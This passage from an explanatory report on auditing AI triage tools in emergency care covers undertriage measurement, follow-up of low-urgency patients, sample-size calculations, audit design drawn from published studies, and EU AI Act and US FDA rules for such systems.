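| All 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 200 (20%) |

The hospital would correctly report that it had cut misses by a fifth, even though patients with unusual symptoms had become worse off.

Breaking the results down by group would reveal this only if each group were large enough. In their subgroup projections, Ashour and colleagues assume that 2.5% of patients are critically ill. At that rate, the TriageGO study included about 2,100 critically ill patients before the tool was introduced and 2,300 after. If triage missed around 25% of them, the study could detect a change in the miss rate of about 3 percentage points. A group that made up 5% of patients would have only about 100 critically ill members in each period, so its miss rate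 would have to change by about 12 points to be distinguishable from chance.

The Copenhagen trial was much smaller, too small to usefully compare the alert's effect in men and women. Only about 200 of the patients in the final comparison were women, and at the overall rates dispatchers would have missed fewer than 20 of their arrests across both trial groups. The 1,110 arrests in the full set of calls would have been enough to roughly compare how often the software itself missed arrests in men and women.

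Patients with unusual symptoms are harder to study than women or older people because no field in the record identifies them. A researcher would have to use the complaint or the recorded call to decide which patients count as having unusual symptoms before looking at the results.

A larger study would still be misleading without follow-up of patients sent home. Suppose nurses miss 25 of 100 critically ill patients, and doctors discover 20 of those 25 in the department. The other five go home and drop out of the data, so the measured miss rate is 20 out of 95, or 21%. Now suppose a tool leaves the nurses' decisions unchanged, but its reassuring ratings lead doctors to send ten of the 25 home. The measured rate falls to 15 out of 90, or 17%. Triage would seem to have improved because twice as many critically ill patients had gone home undiagnosed and were not counted.

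## Using these validation methods to audit AI triage

Because hospitals can lose track of missed patients who go home, an auditor needs separate information about the people whom the system rated as safe to wait. Every method of getting that information has gaps, so an audit has to combine several. A hospital, a regulator or a developer could do it in eight steps:

1. Write down the proxy target and how it can differ from true urgency.
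2. Choose at least two reference standards that fail in different ways.
3. Follow up patients whom the system gave a low urgency.
4. Report the miss rate for each group of patients and each kind of complaint.
5. Have several clinicians re-hear a sample of calls without knowing the outcome.
6. Make test calls with a known right answer.
7. Run paired edits on voice and text.
8. Repeat the tests after every change to the model.

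### Stating the target and choosing reference standards

The auditor can complete the first step in a single sentence. For TriageGO, this means naming the three proxy targets and noting that they may underrate the urgency of heart attacks treated in a catheterisation laboratory, which gives the auditor a place to start.

Two reference standards add little to each other if they share a source. A nurse's urgency level and an expert's rereading of the nurse's notes both depend on what the nurse wrote down, so neither will reveal a symptom that the nurse never asked about. Hospital diagnoses and follow-up phone calls are a better pair, because calls can reach people who stayed at home and hospital records can include people who don't answer the phone.

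With a pair like this, an auditor can also estimate how many urgent patients both standards missed. Suppose hospital records show that 40 of the callers given a low urgency were truly urgent, phone calls to the same callers show 30, and 24 people are on both lists. The records found 24 of the 30 people whom the phone calls found, or 80%. If they also found 80% of all the urgent callers, the total is

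40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

The two lists contain 46 different people, so an estimated total of 50 means about four are on neither list. The estimate assumes that a patient missed by one standard is no more likely than anyone else to be missed by the other. Someone with no phone and no regular doctor will probably be missed by both, so the real total is more likely above 50 than below.

### Following up patients given a low urgency

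Almost all of these patients will turn out to be fine, which makes this step expensive and easy to skip. The auditor should draw a random sample of them, search hospital and death records for everyone in it, and phone as many as possible.

People who don't answer the phone need particular attention, because some of them are in hospital or have died. Suppose the auditor phones 1,000 people, 700 answer, and 7 of those (1%) needed urgent care. If the other 300 needed urgent care at the same rate, the sample contains 10 missed patients. If 5% of the 300 needed it, the sample contains 22.

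A service could also have a clinician see a small random sample of low-urgency patients the same day. This addresses the problem of selective labels, because patients are selected at random rather than because a nurse suspects a problem. The patients also benefit if the clinician finds something wrong.

### Why published rates run from 0.04% to 41%

Before counting errors, the auditor has to define an error and choose the denominator for the error rate. Published undertriage rates differ about a thousandfold, largely because researchers made these two choices differently.

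| Rate | Study | What counted as undertriage | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | Gamst-Jensen and colleagues, Copenhagen | No care in person, then an ambulance call within two hours and a hospital stay | All calls |
| 3.3% | Sax and colleagues, California | Later treatment or use of resources above the nurse's level | All emergency department visits |
| 3.7% | Graversen and colleagues, Danish nurses | A doctor rated the decision as moderately or severely too low | Random calls |
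| 10.3% | The same nurses and calls | The same, including decisions that were mildly too low | Random calls |
| 14% | Dutch study of chest discomfort | Final urgency lower than care within an hour | Patients with a life-threatening illness |
| 18.6% | Sexton and colleagues, England | Urgency lower than care within six hours | Patients admitted within a day |
| 34% | Sax and colleagues, California | Level 3 or lower | Patients who needed critical treatment |
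| 41% | Derkx and colleagues, Netherlands | Advice less urgent than a panel of doctors had agreed | Test calls designed to be difficult |

The table gives two rates for each of two datasets. The Danish rate nearly triples when it includes mild undertriage, and the Californian rate rises tenfold when the denominator changes.

For each reference standard, an audit should therefore publish the counts behind its rates, including how many truly urgent and non-urgent patients the AI rated as high and low urgency. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need and compare it with a study that used the same definition.

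### How many patients an audit needs

The number of truly urgent patients needed to estimate a miss rate is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where p is the expected miss rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For a miss rate of 15% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.05², or about 196.

If 1% of callers are truly urgent, the auditor needs about 19,600 calls to find 196 urgent callers. The auditor needs 196 urgent callers from each group of patients, so checking a language group that makes 5% of the calls means collecting 392,000 calls from the whole service. Showing that two groups differ takes even more patients. The sample sizes in the last two rows of this table give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

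| Purpose | Truly urgent patients per group | Calls per group if 1% are urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a 15% miss rate within 10 points | 49 | 4,900 |
| Estimate a 15% miss rate within 5 points | 196 | 19,600 |
| Tell 15% from 25% | about 250 | about 25,000 |
| Tell 15% from 20% | about 900 | about 90,000 |

The Danish audit needed only 435 calls per group because it measured undertriage as a share of all calls. If 1% of callers had been truly urgent, 435 calls would have included about four of them, far too few to estimate the share of urgent callers who were undertriaged.

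Few services could gather 196 urgent patients for every combination of age, sex, language and complaint, so the auditor should choose a short list of subgroups in advance. An auditor who compares 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about one to look different by chance. The earlier evidence suggests including patients whose main complaint is breathlessness, patients having a heart attack without chest pain, and patients for whom someone else made the call.

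An audit should also check for undertriage among patients who are new to the hospital. In California, Sax and colleagues found that people who were not members of the health plan had a 15% higher risk of undertriage, after adjustment. The nurses in that study could at least see the patient, while a model that relies on past records would have little information about someone new.

### Cheaper samples

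If a hospital register already lists the urgent patients, an auditor can look up how the system rated 196 people whom hospitals diagnosed with a heart attack, instead of checking 19,600 calls. This design takes by far the least work and gives a miss rate directly, but only for heart attacks that a doctor eventually recognised.

Where clinicians have to establish urgency call by call, an auditor can save work with enriched sampling, which means checking more of the calls that are likely to contain an error. Suppose a service takes 20,000 calls, of which 200 are truly urgent. Its AI gives 4,000 callers a high urgency, including 170 of the urgent ones, and misses the other 30. Suppose also that 1,600 of the low-urgency callers have a warning sign, such as ringing again within three days, and that this group includes 24 of the 30. The auditor could check:

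| Calls | Number | Checked | Each checked call counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| High urgency | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 calls |
| Low urgency, warning sign | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1 call |
| Low urgency, no warning sign | 14,400 | 1,440 | 10 calls |

The auditor makes 4,040 checks instead of 20,000, but the margin of error grows from about 5 percentage points to between 8 and 9. A simple random sample of 4,040 calls would have a margin of about 11 points. Most of the added uncertainty comes from the last row, where the auditor expects to find either one missed patient or none, and each one found adds ten to the total. Better warning signs would help more than extra checks in the other two rows.

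A matched case-control study is even cheaper. The researcher collects calls that went wrong and matches each with a few similar calls that did not, as Erkelens and colleagues did with eight ordinary calls for every missed heart attack. This is an efficient way to find out what the bad calls have in common, but it can't show how often they occur, because the researchers chose the ratio of bad calls to ordinary ones. To recover a rate, the auditor has to weight each call by the number of real calls it represents, which requires counting the calls the service received from patients of each age, sex and complaint used in the match.

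### What the healthdirect audits could find

Two audits of healthdirect, Australia's national nurse telephone line, show how much a sampling plan determines the result. The share of callers who ended up with advice to go to an emergency department had risen from about 19% in 2018 to nearly 25%, and the service wanted to know why. McKenzie and Dalach (2021), in *Audit of the healthdirect nurse triage service "Attend an Emergency Department immediately" outcome*, had four clinicians assess 291 calls of four kinds:

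- The software suggested seeing a doctor within 2, 6 or 12 hours, and the nurse raised this to the emergency department.
- The nurse also advised seeing a doctor, but the call ended with the emergency department after the caller's input.
- The advice was to see a doctor within 2, 6 or 12 hours throughout.
- The advice was to go to the emergency department throughout.

The clinicians judged 82% of the final outcomes appropriate and 15% overtriaged, which leaves about 3% undertriaged. In *Audit of the healthdirect nurse triage service outcome*, McKenzie and Shagar (2023) repeated the exercise with 200 calls. Of these, 67% were judged appropriate and 32.5% overtriaged, which leaves one undertriaged call.

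Both audits conclude from the low undertriage that the service is safe, but their design, which suited the question about unnecessary referrals, can't support a general conclusion about safety. Three of the four kinds of call ended in the emergency department, and a caller sent there immediately is undertriaged only if they needed an ambulance. The sample contains no callers who were told to look after themselves or to see a doctor some days later, and the most dangerous undertriage would be among those callers.

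Undertriage at the end of the call could appear only in the third group, and the second audit found none there. If the four groups were of similar size, the third had about 50 calls, and finding no undertriage in that many is compatible with a true undertriage rate of up to 6%.

The audits are more informative about the software. In the first, clinicians reviewed calls where the nurse had raised the urgency of the software's initial advice. They judged that advice too low in 46% of these calls and thought the nurse had corrected almost every error. In the second audit, the figure was 35%. Callers corrected errors too. Among the calls that ended in the emergency department after the caller's input, 15% were still undertriaged after the nurse's decision, but only one call was still undertriaged at the end. An audit of an AI system should likewise record the urgency at each stage. If it records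 only the final outcome, the software will get credit for corrections that nurses and patients made.

The 46% also shows why reweighting matters. Suppose an auditor samples 100 calls in which the nurse raised the software's level and 100 in which the nurse left it alone:

| | Nurse raised the level | Nurse left it alone |
|---|---|---|
| All calls to the service | 500 | 19,500 |
| Calls in the audit | 100 | 100 |
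| Software's level was too low | 46 | 2 |
| Estimated total for the service | 230 | 390 |

Weighting lowers the software's estimated undertriage rate from 24% to 3.1%, and it lowers the share of those errors that the nurses catch from 96% (46 of 48) to 37% (230 of 620). The estimate of 390 missed errors is very uncertain because it comes from two calls. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 1,400, so the auditor should spend the next round of checks on calls whose triage nobody changed.

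### Re-hearing calls, test calls and paired edits

Because experts agree so weakly about single calls, the fifth step needs several raters for each recording, which takes time. Graversen and colleagues gave their 24 doctors two days of training, and each doctor then assessed about 53 calls over nearly four months. At that pace, having five doctors rate each of 200 calls would take about 19 doctors nearly four months.

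Raters should not know the system's decision either, so the auditor can stop the recording before the advice and ask each rater to choose an urgency level. The sample should mix calls that ended badly with ordinary ones. The auditor should also check early that the recordings exist, because the Danish team lost 194 of its selected calls to an IT failure.

Test calls are easier to make to software than to nurses. An auditor can connect actors to a copy of the system that can't dispatch anything, so the actors can report even a heart attack or a stroke. Some calls should still go to the live system through the ordinary telephone line, because a poor connection or a failed transfer to a nurse won't show up in the copy.

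Paired edits should include both changes that ought to affect the triage decision and changes that ought not to. A system that sends everyone to the emergency department, or tells everyone to stay at home, will treat calm and frantic callers alike, so treating them alike isn't enough to show that it judges urgency well. The head injury and the malaria tablets in the Dutch test calls are good models for edits that ought to matter. For edits that ought not to, an actor can read the same script calmly and in a panic, or in two accents, and an auditor of written messages can add typos or a relative's reassurance. The most useful cases for these edits are those near the system's cut-off.

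The auditor should first run the unedited case several times to see how often the answer changes by itself, then check whether edits change the answer more often in one direction than the other. Reliably detecting a net bias of four percentage points, like DeepSeek-V3.1's against women, takes about 590 pairs of cases, which software can process quickly. The test of two accents on human nurses would need 870 calls by actors and could detect only a larger difference.

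### What changes when software does the triage

Auditors can give software an identical case as often as they like, which makes paired edits easy to run, whereas a nurse can't hear the same caller twice as if for the first time. They can also run a new model on live calls without showing anyone its output, then compare that output with what later happened to patients. This way, the model's advice can't affect the treatment that serves as the reference standard. Replaying old recordings is less useful for a system that asks its own questions, because the recording contains only the answers to the nurse's questions.

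Reruns don't create new patients, however. If a system gives much the same answer to every variant of a case, many variants are worth little more than one. The usual correction is

effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of prompts, k is the number of variants of each case, and ρ measures how alike the results for one case are, from 0 to 1. The main test of ChatGPT Health had 64 emergency prompts, made from four vignettes in 16 variants each. With ρ at 0.5, they would be worth between seven and eight independent emergencies.

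Software can also repeat the same error at every hospital that uses it. Suppose each nurse has a 20% chance of missing a certain kind of heart attack. If a patient rings twice and reaches two nurses whose errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4%. Real nurses share some blind spots, so the true figure would be higher. But if software misses 20% of these patients because of the words they use, those who ring back and say the same thing will mostly get the same answer, as will similar patients at other hospitals. However, hospitals using the same version can pool their audits and correct an error for everyone at once. Each should still check its own cut-offs and callers.

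An audit's results apply only to the version tested. The second healthdirect audit covers calls from September 2022 to February 2023, but the service replaced its triage software in March 2023. A supplier can change a language model overnight, perhaps without telling the hospital. The hospital should store the version number with every decision, require notice of changes in its contract, and keep a private set of test cases to run on each new version.

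A hospital should compare the results of the old and new versions case by case. If the old version missed 30 of 196 urgent patients and the new one misses 28, the new one looks slightly better. But it may have caught 14 of the earlier misses and missed 12 patients whom the old version caught. If most of those 12 are breathless callers, the hospital should not install the new version.

### What EU law requires of emergency triage

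The EU's AI Act includes emergency triage in its list of high-risk uses, Annex III. The list covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, set priorities for dispatching help, or triage emergency patients. Lawmakers postponed the requirements for these systems in July 2026 because of delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text, which sets these dates:

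| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on AI that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for emergency triage and for emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market |

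Otherwise, a system put on the market before the new requirements take effect has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore keep using a tool released in 2027 indefinitely without its developer meeting the requirements.

The European Commission's draft guidelines explain which products the triage category covers. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). In the Commission's examples, software is high-risk if it listens to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening illness and helps the call-taker classify the calls. Software that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords is not covered.

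The Commission's high-risk list also includes tools that prioritise emergency department patients "without performing clinical assessment". A developer could argue that a model like TriageGO, which estimates the probability of critical illness, does perform clinical assessment and is a medical device. If that argument succeeded and the device had to be assessed by an outside body, the later date of August 2028 would apply.

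Several of the requirements match steps in the audit. Developers must document what the system is designed to optimise for and what they assume their data measure. They must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, report its accuracy for specific groups, and monitor it after sale. They must also examine their data for biases that could affect health, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as happens when a model learns from its own earlier decisions.

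These provisions don't set a maximum miss rate or specify a reference standard. A developer might satisfy them by reporting accuracy against nurses' urgency levels in every group, even if the nurses undertriage one group. Technical standards may eventually be more specific, but only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

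The amendments do make one part of the audit easier. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows hospitals and other users to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems had this permission. Hospitals aren't required to check for bias, and if they do, they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A hospital that wants to repeat its audit therefore has to plan to collect the data again.

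The Act requires a new official assessment only when an update is a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An update that shifts a few misses from one group of patients to another might not qualify, so a hospital shouldn't wait for an official assessment before repeating its own tests.

### Emotion recognition

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes the voice. A model that scores how frightened a caller sounds will therefore be high-risk from December 2027. The existing ban concerns workplaces and education, so it doesn't generally apply to callers, but it can apply to staff. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the example of a call centre that uses voice recognition to track its employees' emotions.

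Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, according to Freshfields, so software that detects breathlessness from pauses in speech probably falls outside the definition of emotion recognition. CMS adds that inferring emotion from written text doesn't count either, because text alone isn't biometric data. The rules on emotion recognition therefore wouldn't cover a model that ranks patients' messages by how distressed they seem, although it could still be high-risk as an emergency triage system. Combining functions doesn't avoid the rules, because under the draft guidelines, as Osborne Clarke explains, one high-risk module makes the whole system high-risk.

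The Act also requires organisations to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* confirms that the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, despite the other delays.

### US device rules

US federal law has no similar list of high-risk uses. Federal oversight of triage software depends mainly on whether it is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A triage nurse with a few seconds to read a score can't easily do that, so emergency triage tools are unlikely to qualify. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly.

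A law passed in December 2022 lets the manufacturer of software that counts as a medical device get a plan for future changes authorised in advance, then make those changes without a new application. The plan is an obvious place to commit to rerunning a fixed set of test cases. Device law has no separate category for emotion recognition, so how the FDA treats a voice model depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do.
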